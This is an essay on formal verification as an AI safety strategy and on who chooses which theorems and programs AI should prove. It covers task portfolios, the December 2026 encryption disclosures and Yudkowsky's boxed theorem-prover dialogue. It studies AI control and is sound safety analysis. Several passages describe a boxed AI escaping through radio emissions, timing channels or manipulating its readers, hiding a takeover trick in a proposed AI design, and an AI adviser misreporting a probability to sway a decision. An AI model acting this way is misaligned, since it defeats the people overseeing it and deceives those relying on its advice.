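# Who chooses what AI should prove and build: task selection as open-ended planning

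## What a formally specified task settles and what it leaves open

Formal verification means proving, in steps that a machine can check, that a mathematical claim is true or that a program meets its written specification. For decades this was slow work for specialists. AI systems now write long proofs of this kind, and some researchers see this as a way to keep powerful AI safe. They would give it only tasks with a formal definition of success, such as proving a theorem or writing a program along with a proof that it works, and have a small, fixed program check the result. People would then need to trust only the checking program and their own understanding of what they had asked for, rather than the AI.

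Someone still has to choose the theorems and programs, put them in order, pay for the computing and decide what to do with the results. How much the judging program helps with this work depends on what the program does, as a small example shows.

### A sorting program and its proof

Take a program that sorts lists of numbers. Given 3, 1, 2, 1, it should return 1, 1, 2, 3. Sorting is the stock example for any language of this kind, and *Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on one such language, opens its evaluation with it. A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a result must satisfy. For sorting it has two clauses. The output must be in order, so that each number is no larger than the next. The output must also be a permutation of the input: the same numbers, each as many times as before. With p(L) for the list that program p returns when given the list L, the specification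 is:

for every list L: Sorted(p(L)) and Permutation(L, p(L))

Almost the same specification appears in *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations on verified programming. It requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. Both requirements are necessary. A program that always returns an empty list meets the first, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and a program that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

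Only a proof can establish that a program meets this specification, because there are infinitely many lists and tests can cover only finitely many of them. Insertion sort, the textbook's method, sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the number it set aside just before the first one that is at least as large. The proof follows the structure of the program. An empty list is already sorted. Suppose the program works for every list of n numbers. Given n + 1 numbers, it sorts n of them correctly, by assumption, and the insertion keeps the order without losing or duplicating anything. So the program works for n + 1 numbers as well, and therefore for lists of every length.

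A *checker* is a program that tests whether a result meets its specification. A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Such programs can be short. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites one with 300 lines of Python that handles essentially all mainstream mathematics and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. The core of Lean, the language in which most AI systems now write proofs, is a few thousand lines, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

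A proof, program or design that has passed its checker is a *verified artifact*. In the sorting case, Frade's *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* describes two parts of the artifact, one that computes the sorted list and a certificate that the list is correct. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) shows a verified search program with the specification, code and proof hints in different colours.

### The task as a formula

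All tasks of this kind have one form:

find x such that V(s, x) = 1

Here s is the specification, V is the checker and x is whatever someone submits. V returns 1 if it accepts x and 0 otherwise. A *formally specified task* is one that is complete when the checker accepts the result. When the task is to prove a theorem, s is its statement and x is the proof. When the task is to write a sorting program, s is the two-clause condition above and x is a program together with its proof.

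V takes only two finite texts, s and x, so the same pair always gets the same verdict, regardless of who wrote x, why they wrote it, or whether anyone needs the program. A 1 means that the program meets s, but a 0 means only that x contains no valid proof that it does, and the program may still be correct. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* calls one such case the "prover-limited zone", where a program passes its tests but no machine-checked verdict arrives within the budget.

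V is a mathematical function, but the checkers people run are software on real machines, which can have bugs and which a hostile submission can attack. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends increasingly strict precautions and reserves the strictest for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". For these cases, someone first writes a "challenge" file, which is s, in a trusted environment. The other party submits a "solution" file, which is x. A tool then checks that the theorem in the solution matches the one in the challenge exactly, down to every definition it uses, that several independently written checkers accept the proof, and that the proof relies on no unauthorised assumptions. Even then, users must trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the machine building the submission is isolated, and that no bug is common to all the checkers. They must also trust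 the person who wrote the challenge.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went through checks of this sort in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. Several independent checkers accepted it within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The statement also had to be checked, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that reviewers used two comparison tools to confirm that it was identical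 to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

### Why the formula appeals to people worried about AI

Suppose someone tells a capable AI system to raise a company's profits. Success depends on customers, rivals and regulators, so predicting their behavior helps the system, and influencing it helps more. A system that does this is *outcome-steering*, which means choosing actions by predicting their effects on the world and preferring some effects to others. Much of the fear of advanced AI is about outcome-steering by a system whose preferences differ from ours.

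Proving a theorem may take as much intelligence as making a profit, or more. But the formal system determines what counts as a proof, and no customer or regulator can change that. Writing a sorting program and proving the Riemann hypothesis are both *closed tasks*, meaning that the work can be done and checked without modelling or influencing the outside world. The hope is that people could get a lot of hard intellectual work out of an AI system without ever giving it a reason to think about people.

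*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an early version of the idea, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The rationale is that a model that had never learned to model humans would be much worse at tricking them.

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on checking instead. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and a valid proof is valid even if a hostile system wrote it. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack. He and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, and would have humans write the specifications with AI assistance. The same asymmetry motivates *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, which starts from the problem that AI output is easy to generate and hard to audit. Avni,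 Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, want AI systems to attach a machine-checkable proof to their answers, because humans may not be able to understand the reasoning behind the answers. The British research agency ARIA has funded work in this direction, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* extends the goal from code to chip designs, scientific models and physical control systems.

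The approach covers only what someone can prove or disprove, as *Proofs, Not Prayers* concedes. A less obvious gap is that the formula defines success but does not limit how a system searches for x. If the task is to find the two prime factors of a large number, the checker only has to multiply them. An AI system could calculate the factors or break into the computer of the person who chose them, and V would return 1 either way. This gap is presumably why the STEM AI proposal adds transparency tools to confirm that the model is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox, and why Lean's maintainers isolate the machine on which they build an untrusted submission.

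### What the checker never decides

A person who has V, and an AI system that is good at finding x, still has to decide:

- which s to write
- whether s captures what its writer meant
- which task to do first
- how much computing to spend on each task
- when to give up on one
- whether to release the result, and to whom

People who agree about the method already disagree about the order of work. De Moura would start with cryptography, because all other software relies on it, then move to core libraries, storage engines, the code that reads incoming messages, and compilers. Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories against hostile AI, then the chips AI runs on and the factories that make them. A checker's output can't settle this disagreement, because it would be the same 1 for the last item on either list as for the first.

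Budgets have always been the main constraint in this field. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the proof of seL4, a small operating-system core of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work for each line of the program. Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs take much less work, but someone will still have to decide how long to keep trying. The best evidence on that decision comes from *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI agents to write and verify 43 whole software repositories. The strongest agent finished 27. In one repository, an earlier round of runs left 7 of 79 specifications unproved, and a later run with the same model proved all 79, so stopping after the earlier round would have been a mistake. In another, an agent repeatedly tried the same intermediate step across 16 scratch files and ended with 17 of 48 specifications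 proved. An observer can't tell the two cases apart until a proof is found.

Some formal specifications are impossible to satisfy. One pair in the benchmark required a function both to accept and to reject the character "=", a contradiction that human reviewers had missed. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible, and one agent exposed the error this way. Such proofs can settle some tasks that no amount of searching for a program would, but a person still has to decide when to start looking for a proof of impossibility instead of a program.

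Formal verification also leaves open whether a program should be released. In two of the repositories, agents submitted fully verified programs that are too slow to ship. One repository was a Lean version of a popular Python library for keeping data in order. The original library finds a position in a list by repeatedly halving the list, which is fast but awkward to reason about. An agent replaced this with insertion sort and a plain scan from the front, and its version met all 49 specifications, none of which covered speed. Building a list of a million items that way takes on the order of a trillion steps, while a good method takes about 20 million. In the other repository, for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest cost, three agents each submitted a program that tries every possible assignment, which means about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities for 20 workers.

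### A faithful specification and a worthwhile one

The slow list library shows how a specification can capture part of what people want and leave out the rest. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appeared twice. Either reading makes a good s, and only the person who asked can say which one is right.

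Experts miss such faults too. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the output to appear in both inputs and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In mathematics, the corresponding danger is a misleading label. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write down a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove something else.

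One can gain confidence in a specification s by trying it on examples, or by altering correct outputs and seeing whether it rejects them, as Lahiri recommends. In one chapter, *Software Foundations* defines "sorted" in more than one way and has readers prove two of the definitions equivalent. An earlier edition of that chapter, Princeton's *Insertion Sort*, notes that "you can't prove that you have the right specification." All these methods test whether s is *faithful*, that is, whether it matches what its writer meant.

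A task can be faithfully specified and still not be worth doing. Thousands of students could verify insertion sort from the same textbook chapter, each with a faithful specification and a valid proof, but nobody would need the thousandth program. A worthwhile task can also have an unfaithful specification. De Moura describes an AI system rewriting a library that encrypts internet traffic, where the code's running time must not depend on the secret key, because an attacker could otherwise learn the key by timing the code. If the specification omitted that condition, a proof could succeed even though the library leaked the key.

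In 1984, Barry Boehm drew a similar distinction in software engineering between verification and validation, which lecture slides from UC Irvine phrase as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Once the specification s exists, running the checker is enough to answer the first question. The second question combines "is this the right specification for my purpose?" and "is this the right purpose?"

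Recent writing on AI and proof also often fails to separate the faithfulness of a specification from the choice of its purpose. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes to "let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question", which leaves the human both to confirm that the formal statement matches the informal one and to decide what to ask in the first place. Miranda suspects that deciding what to ask is the part people may be unable to outsource. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, and answers that a public specification opens the values in it to inspection but does not settle them. Kleppmann asks a narrower question about faithfulness, which is whether the properties someone proved are the ones they cared about. Researchers are making progress on that question, but the choice of purpose has had much less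 attention.

In practice, people choose many purposes at once. The tasks they choose, with the order and resources given to each, make up a *portfolio*. *Portfolio planning* means deciding which tasks enter the portfolio, in what order, for what ends, and what to do with the results. Is portfolio planning *unconfined*, meaning that no fixed boundary limits which facts about the world bear on the right answer? If such a boundary existed, someone might be able to specify the choice of tasks formally and give it to a machine on the same terms as the sorting program. Can people keep portfolio planning for themselves, or will it pass to AI systems by *delegation*? Delegation happens whenever an AI system makes the decision, whether or not a person formally approves it.

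## Why choosing the tasks means planning over the real world

Whether portfolio planning is unconfined depends on what a planner must know to get it right. Writing the choice as a formula, as with the single task, makes this easier to see.

### The portfolio as a formula

A plan is an ordered list of pairs:

π = (s₁, r₁), (s₂, r₂), …, (sₖ, rₖ)

Each s is a specification, and k is the number of tasks the budget covers. Each r is a release decision for the result. Its owners might publish it, show it to a government, sell it, hold it back until some later event, or delete it. The portfolio problem is then:

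choose π to maximise E[U(W) | π]

W is the world that results from carrying out the plan. U assigns that world a number for how good the planner considers it. E is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under the plan.

In outline this resembles the formula for one task, find x such that V(s, x) = 1, because both describe a search for something that scores well. The terms have little else in common:

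| | One formally specified task | A portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| What one searches for | x, a finite text | π, an ordered list of specifications and release decisions |
| What gets the score | the text | the world after people have used the results |
| What gives the score | V, a fixed program | U, somebody's values |
| What the score depends on | s and x | any fact that affects what people do with the results |
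| When the score is available | when the checker stops | perhaps years later, and only for the plan someone carried out |

The planner must choose before W exists, and so has to predict it. Choosing tasks by their predicted effects is outcome-steering, which closed tasks were meant to keep an AI system from having to do. Whoever fills the portfolio is steering outcomes, whether that is a person, a committee or a model.

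The planner has to predict whether people will adopt each result, who will use it, who might misuse it, what rivals will do, and how the results will work together. People often get these predictions wrong. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the code locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The order to use them was clear, but resentment in the military delayed them for years, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros. Misuse can be just as hard to foresee. In the same decade, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers translated his book and used it for their stealth bomber. Results also change each other's effects, as when radio made the telephone mobile.

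### Two slots and three tasks

Suppose the budget covers two of three candidate tasks. M is verified software for moving an organisation's systems to new encryption. A is an algorithm that weakens the encryption in use today. C is a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) and is unrelated to M and A.

Let M be worth 4 and C be worth 2. If A comes out before people have adopted M, it is worth −6, because thieves and spies can use it to read other people's secrets. If it comes out afterwards, it is worth 3, as a piece of mathematics and a reason never to go back to the old methods. Suppose for now that users adopt M at once and that the owners release every result as soon as they have it.

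| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| M, then A | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| M and C, in either order | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| A, then M | −6 + 4 = −2 |
| A and C, in either order | −6 + 2 = −4 |

Every proof passes verification in every row. The best plan and the plan worth −2 produce the same two verified artifacts and differ only in their order. The planner also can't score each task separately and take the top two, because A has no score independent of the rest of the plan.

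Now let there be a chance q that users do not adopt M in time, so that A comes out while they still depend on the old encryption. If they adopt M late, M still brings its 4, and the plan "M, then A" is worth

4 + 3(1 − q) − 6q = 7 − 9q

The plan "M with C" is worth 6 whatever q is. The two plans are worth the same at q = 1/9, so A is the better use of the second slot if the chance of late adoption is below about 11 percent, and C is better above that. The threshold stays the same if users never adopt M, because both plans then lose 4. To find out whether the chance is above or below 11 percent, the planner would have to look beyond the specifications of M, A and C to old equipment that nobody can upgrade, the budgets of banks and hospitals, the supply of engineers, and how seriously managers take warnings.

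The release decisions add another possibility. The planner could have A found, hold it until people have adopted M, and delete it if they do not. With a deleted result counted as worth nothing, the plan is worth 7 − 3q, and it beats the compiler as long as q is below 1/3. But secrets leak. If adoption is late and the held result leaks in the meantime with chance ℓ, the threshold becomes

q = 1/(3 + 6ℓ)

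This is 1/3 with no risk of a leak, 1/6 with an even chance of one, and back to 1/9 if a leak is certain, so the right mathematics to work on now depends partly on how good the owner's security is.

Once somebody has supplied the values and probabilities, choosing the best plan is a closed task. A computer can pick the largest number in a table, and a checker can confirm that it did. This would be useful for longer lists, because 100 tasks and 10 slots allow about 6 × 10¹⁹ ordered plans. But in this example the 4, the −6, the 3, the 2 and the q all came from outside this calculation.

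### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

M and A have real counterparts. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they were there from the start. They do not affect the "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. The counterpart of M is the move to those standards, which was already under way.

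The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks of this kind. Both had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish earlier. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had also received a briefing and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

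A checker could confirm that such a weakness is real, but it would output 1 whether the owners published the result or kept it secret. In the terms of the example, the companies had found A before the world had finished M, and releasing A immediately would have been the plan worth −2. They held A back and used only the fact that they had found it to speed up M. The real stakes were probably smaller than the invented −6, since both companies and the US government judged that there was no immediate threat to the public.

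Anthropic had twice decided to publish in the preceding months. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. According to its explanation, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the main result speeds up attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The other three papers raised the company's confidence in another kind of lattice, which those two standards do not use. Going by the companies' own explanations, the weaknesses that both withheld differed from the attacks Anthropic published in affecting schemes and keys that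 people use.

A proof does not contain that information. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, says of the lattice papers that even a formally verified proof may not have the security consequences people attribute to it. Holding results back also has drawbacks. Anthropic had shared the lattice work privately before publishing it, and rumours spread. Elliot Glazer, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, blamed the weeks of secrecy for a needless panic over a harmless result. Knodel would have preferred that everyone wait quietly for the disclosure.

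The case also shows that "defence first" is too simple a rule. HAWK was a candidate for the new encryption, and finding a flaw in a candidate is most useful before anyone depends on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this argument in July, writing that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is in the middle of replacing its encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026). So an attack on present encryption should come out after M, but an attack on a candidate for M before it. To tell them apart, the planner has to know how close each scheme is to adoption.

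Adoption dates also vary. Britain's timetable has the highest-priority services moving by 2031 and everyone else by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*. If OpenAI published its findings in 2028, that would be after M for OpenAI but before M for a British service on schedule. For some data, M is already too late. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. The 3 for releasing A after M is therefore too high wherever old secrets still matter. Waiting too long is also risky because other laboratories may find the same weaknesses, as the joint statement points out.

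### Two older versions of the idea

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, drew much the same contrast half a century earlier. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what people usually require of a "well structured" problem. There must be a definite test for solutions and a mechanical way of applying it. It must be possible to represent the starting point, the goal, every step between them and any knowledge the solver might pick up on the way. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation must reflect the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All this must take only a practical amount of computing.

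Finding a proof in formal logic meets the requirement of a test once there is a mechanical proof checker. It also meets the requirement about the outside world, because the proof does not depend on the outside world. Designing a house meets almost none of the requirements. The architect starts without a definite test for a good house and cannot list the possible materials in advance (Simon's list includes camel hides and ice). Drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, for example, which Simon assumes was unintended.

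Architects manage by breaking the work into parts. Once the house has a shape and walls, and someone has looked up the coldest likely winter temperature, the heating system is a fairly ordinary engineering problem. Simon calls house design well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large". This describes a portfolio of formally specified tasks even better, since each part comes with a perfect test. Simon also noticed that the order in which the parts are designed shapes the whole, as in the M and A problem, though here there is no enemy. An architect who designs the facade before the floor plan ends up with a different house.

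Simon argued that the line between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that AI would need no new kind of mechanism to solve the ill-structured ones. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, re-examined this claim after 40 years of research and supported it, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure. Simon's analysis supports the claim that a plan can lack a checker even when every part of it has one, but not the broader claim that only people can choose the tasks.

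Work on differential technology development argues that the order in which technologies arrive is important. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, quotes his example of molecular nanotechnology, where defences should come first. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle that governments and funders should change when technologies arrive so that one can reduce the risk of another. They say this requires the ability to foresee the effects and to change the timing, and find that both are sometimes possible.

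The order in which people build technologies would matter even if they eventually built every important one they could, a conjecture Sandberg takes seriously in his chapter. He gives new encryption as a clear example, since researchers are building it before quantum computers can break the old kind. He also suggests that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas.

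He also says foresight is easiest when the danger follows from what the technology is, when the technology improves in small steps, and when it spreads slowly. The −6 for A is a fairly safe guess by the first test, since A only weakens encryption. The 2 for C may be the least certain number in the example, because Sandberg thinks general-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge, and people can use a verified compiler to build almost anything, including malicious software.

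This literature is about whole technologies, often over decades, while a portfolio may consist of single proofs that take days. Most single proofs will not affect when any technology arrives, but the few that do are a problem for the planner.

### Would a fixed list be enough?

Drawing up a list of worthwhile tasks once, for people and machines to work through, seems to make all this forecasting unnecessary. Software security seems a good place to try this, because everyone agrees that important programs should have fewer vulnerabilities. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to translate widely used open-source libraries from the old languages C and C++ into Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. By one estimate, such errors cause about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. A new non-profit would secure 100 million lines before 2030, for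 about $100 million. The Rust code would later serve as a stepping stone to formal verification.

Bradley and Sastry don't give a fixed list of libraries to translate. They leave the new organisation to choose them by weighing how popular a library is, how well it is maintained, how much it matters for security and how hard it is to translate. They want a board with members from the National Security Agency and other bodies to keep the work on national priorities. They count adoption as part of success, and their budget has $10 million in grants for library maintainers, compared with $5 million for AI services. Their estimate of $2 billion in savings assumes, among other things, that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities. That rate depends on how attackers behave, and Bradley and Sastry expect them to turn to other methods as memory errors disappear.

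A list can also miss things from the start. One of their examples of critical software maintained by a few volunteers is Log4j, a library whose flaw exposed systems around the world in 2021. That flaw was not a memory error, so a list of libraries with unsafe memory handling would have left out Log4j. A list can also go out of date suddenly. De Moura's plan for verifying the world's software starts with cryptography, as the previous section described. If a team had spent 2026 proving a library correct for one of the weakened algorithms, the proof would still be valid in December, but the library would be much less useful.

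Lists are still worth having. In the example, someone who writes down "M, then C" and sticks to it gets 6 even if adoption is late, which is at most 1 short of the best plan, and doesn't need to estimate q. Where the candidates include plenty of plainly defensive work, sticking to that work may lose little value. The AI system doing the work doesn't need to know the reasons behind the list, and the people in charge need to think about the world only when they revise it. But whoever wrote the first version had to know enough about the world to leave A off.

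### Some choices need less of the world than others

Simon would have objected to the sharp division that the term "unconfined" suggests between tasks one can choose without leaving a formal system and tasks one cannot. By his strict requirements, even theorem proving is not entirely well structured, because a good prover may borrow an analogy or a method from outside the formal language.

Some choices between tasks need almost no knowledge of the world. When an agent has 79 specifications to prove in one repository, the best order depends mostly on which proofs help with which others. An agent deciding whether to verify a compiler's arithmetic or optimiser first needs some idea of what the compiler's users run. To decide whether to look for A, it needs to know about banks, spies and standards committees.

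This correction is fair and useful because people could hand over narrow choices on nearly the same terms as the tasks themselves. But it does not supply the missing boundary, because nobody can say beforehand which facts will be irrelevant, even when most of them turn out to be. The Soviet censors treated Ufimtsev's work as a narrow matter of physics. Anthropic described its lattice papers as theoretical, but it could judge the main result harmless only after testing whether that result could threaten widely used systems.

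Someone could limit the planner to, say, work on a single compiler. The planner's problem would then be narrow, but only because that person had already solved the wider problem of choosing what to work on.

### Science manages without a planner

Nobody computes E[U(W) | π] for the whole of science. Researchers choose problems based on their curiosity, their training, what their rivals are doing and which grants are available. The results have been good enough that having a central office choose which theorems to prove sounds like a step backwards. On this view, nobody needs to solve the portfolio problem.

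Sandberg's chapter offers a way to judge this, through what he and others call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing some result would do harm, and that ten laboratories have it. All mean well, but each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 50 laboratories it is about 0.92. Having many independent planners is therefore dangerous for a result like A, and it helps if they share what they know. By the same arithmetic, a variety of judges makes useful defensive work more likely to happen, because M needs only one funder, even if all the others fail to see its value.

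How well science does without a planner therefore depends on the mix of results it produces. There is little reason to want central control over most of mathematics, where a bad choice wastes a few years of somebody's time. But the two companies that separately found December's weaknesses coordinated with each other and with a government before saying anything in public.

When science has no central planner, many people each plan a small part of it. A doctoral student picks a problem that looks solvable and that other people will care about. A grant committee guesses what each proposal will lead to. Sandberg remarks that there are so many possible inventions that somebody must always decide which to explore. Each of these people predicts a small part of W and uses their own values in place of U. An AI company that can run a thousand provers at once takes over many of these decisions, however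 it makes them.

### Planning does not require dangerous goals

A further objection is that choosing tasks does mean modelling the world, but that this is no reason to worry, since a weather service models the world too. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* develops this point. Drexler treats intelligence as a resource that people can organise, and denies that a system good at planning must have large ambitions of its own. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, others would criticise them, people would choose, and specialised systems would carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets. Drexler argues that a system whose job is to finish an assignment on time has no need to gather power or protect itself. Systems that persistently pursue unlimited goals might well do both, Drexler accepts, but he regards such goals as a design choice that capable AI does not require.

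This is logically correct. A choice's dependence on predictions about people does not show that the person choosing has sinister aims, and the portfolio formula doesn't specify how far U reaches or who holds it. A committee with modest aims can also solve the problem, whether well or badly.

But the objection changes the grounds for trust. The case for giving AI only formally specified tasks was that the checker makes the system's motives almost irrelevant. There is no checker for advice about which proofs to seek, so its users have to rely on the adviser's honesty or on an arrangement like Drexler's, in which rival systems catch each other's errors. Drexler argues that such rivals would find it hard to collude because they have opposed roles and different training. The design is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it on decisions of this kind, and it lists deceptive systems and human misuse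 among the remaining risks.

In the example, a small lie would be enough to change the decision. Suppose a person decides between A and C on the advice of an AI system, and the true chance of late adoption is 12 percent. "M, then A" is then worth 5.92 and "M with C" is worth 6, so C is the better choice. If the system reports 10 percent instead, "M, then A" appears to be worth 6.1 and the person chooses A. An honest expert forecasting how quickly organisations update their software could easily be off by more than two percentage points.

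## The theorem-prover thought experiment and the proofs of 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that anyone can name a theorem worth more than everything else on the planner's list combined. Such a theorem would make choosing a portfolio easy, because the planner would put it first and forecasts about banks and standards committees would hardly matter. Yudkowsky made his case in a short dialogue, years before AI systems could prove hard theorems. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof in November 2026 lets us check part of what he wrote.

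### The provability oracle

In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, called an oracle. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its builders can give it the stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, and that this goal is hard to formalise. He adds that an AI able to act in the world might protect people from hostile AIs, while an oracle can do much less. The exception is if someone asks the oracle how to build the AI that acts, but then the oracle is no easier to build safely than that AI.

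Alice adds one restriction after another, and Bob finds something wrong each time:

| Restriction | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| The AI sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and one radio link for its answers | Currents in its circuits give off radio waves, which it might learn to control |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
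| Nobody tells it about humans | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | The timing of the answer can carry extra information |
| People control the timing | A few bits seem too few to be interesting |
| People use those bits to ask which of two policies is better for the world | It can pick the answer that leads towards a hostile AI |

Alice's last design removes nearly everything. People write the theorems beforehand in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual axioms of mathematics. The AI outputs a proof, which goes straight into a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this system might work.

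The design checks whether V(s, x) = 1, where x is the AI's proposed proof of the theorem s, then discards x and reports only the result. If the verifier is sound, nothing the AI outputs can produce a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. If the theorem has a proof, the AI can either supply it or withhold it. Its only influence is therefore one choice between 0 and 1, and it can mislead people only by withholding a proof. By contrast, an AI that compares two policies can choose either answer freely, and nobody can check it.

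Bob then calls the system useless. Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says it would advance mathematics, perhaps further than humans could in 200 years. Bob replies that he has heard this before from people who want their favourite project to count as decisive, when it is only one contribution to a big pool. MIRI's own mathematics doesn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis. Its researchers have hardly ever spent more than about a week knowing exactly which theorem they wanted but not whether it was true. If they had owned the system from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by only a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

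So Alice proposes that the AI suggest theorems too. For example, it might show people the form of a "tiling agent", MIRI's term for an AI that can build successors it has good reason to trust. Bob is now very worried. An AI that outlines a design for future AIs and proves something about it could hide a trick in the design that lets it take over, even if the proof is valid. By letting the AI choose what to prove, Alice has given it a rich channel to the outside world and many ways to influence how people build AI. The dishonest adviser in the encryption example was in the same position and could change the decision without giving a false proof.

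### Limited tasks need valuable goals

Alice's box is an extreme case of a *task-based AGI*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most of the intellectual work that people can. A task-based AGI follows a series of orders from people, each limited enough in scope that the system can complete it with bounded effort and then stop. Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", in contrast to a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own.

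A genie should be easier to make safe for several reasons. It can ask its users what they meant, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its builders also only have to specify how to do one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, which may be simpler than describing everything people value.

All of this assumes that users can find goals that are both safe to assign and valuable enough to matter, or, in the terms used here, that somebody has already done the portfolio planning. The idea's proponents also recognised the problem of moral hazard. Users of a genie face temptation every time they give it a new order, while builders of a sovereign face it mainly during construction.

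### One proof to save the world

In a debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky said that if an AI could save the world just by outputting a machine-readable proof, research on theorem provers would "immediately trump everything else". *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post by azsantosk, quotes the exchange.

Yudkowsky imagined aliens promising to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard statement about the prime factors of whole numbers. People could try to build a shallow mathematical mind that memorised huge numbers of proof patterns by practising against itself and searched very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do. Such a system might prove the conjecture and be no good at manipulating people. Yudkowsky was not sure this would work, because human mathematicians constantly set themselves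 goals when they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and they use the same mental abilities to make tools and deal with each other.

In a later discussion, a reader asked why AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend, could not itself be the theorem. Yudkowsky answered that people would be much closer to survival if they could state such a theorem, but that they can't. His colleague Nate Soares explained why with a small piece of notation. Let A be the possible actions and O the possible outcomes. A description of the world, d, gives the outcome of each action. An agent f takes such a description and returns an action:

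f : (A → O) → A

Someone might ask for a proof that a certain f always picks the best action. That f is easy to write down, with U again standing for how good an outcome is:

f(d) = the action a for which U(d(a)) is largest

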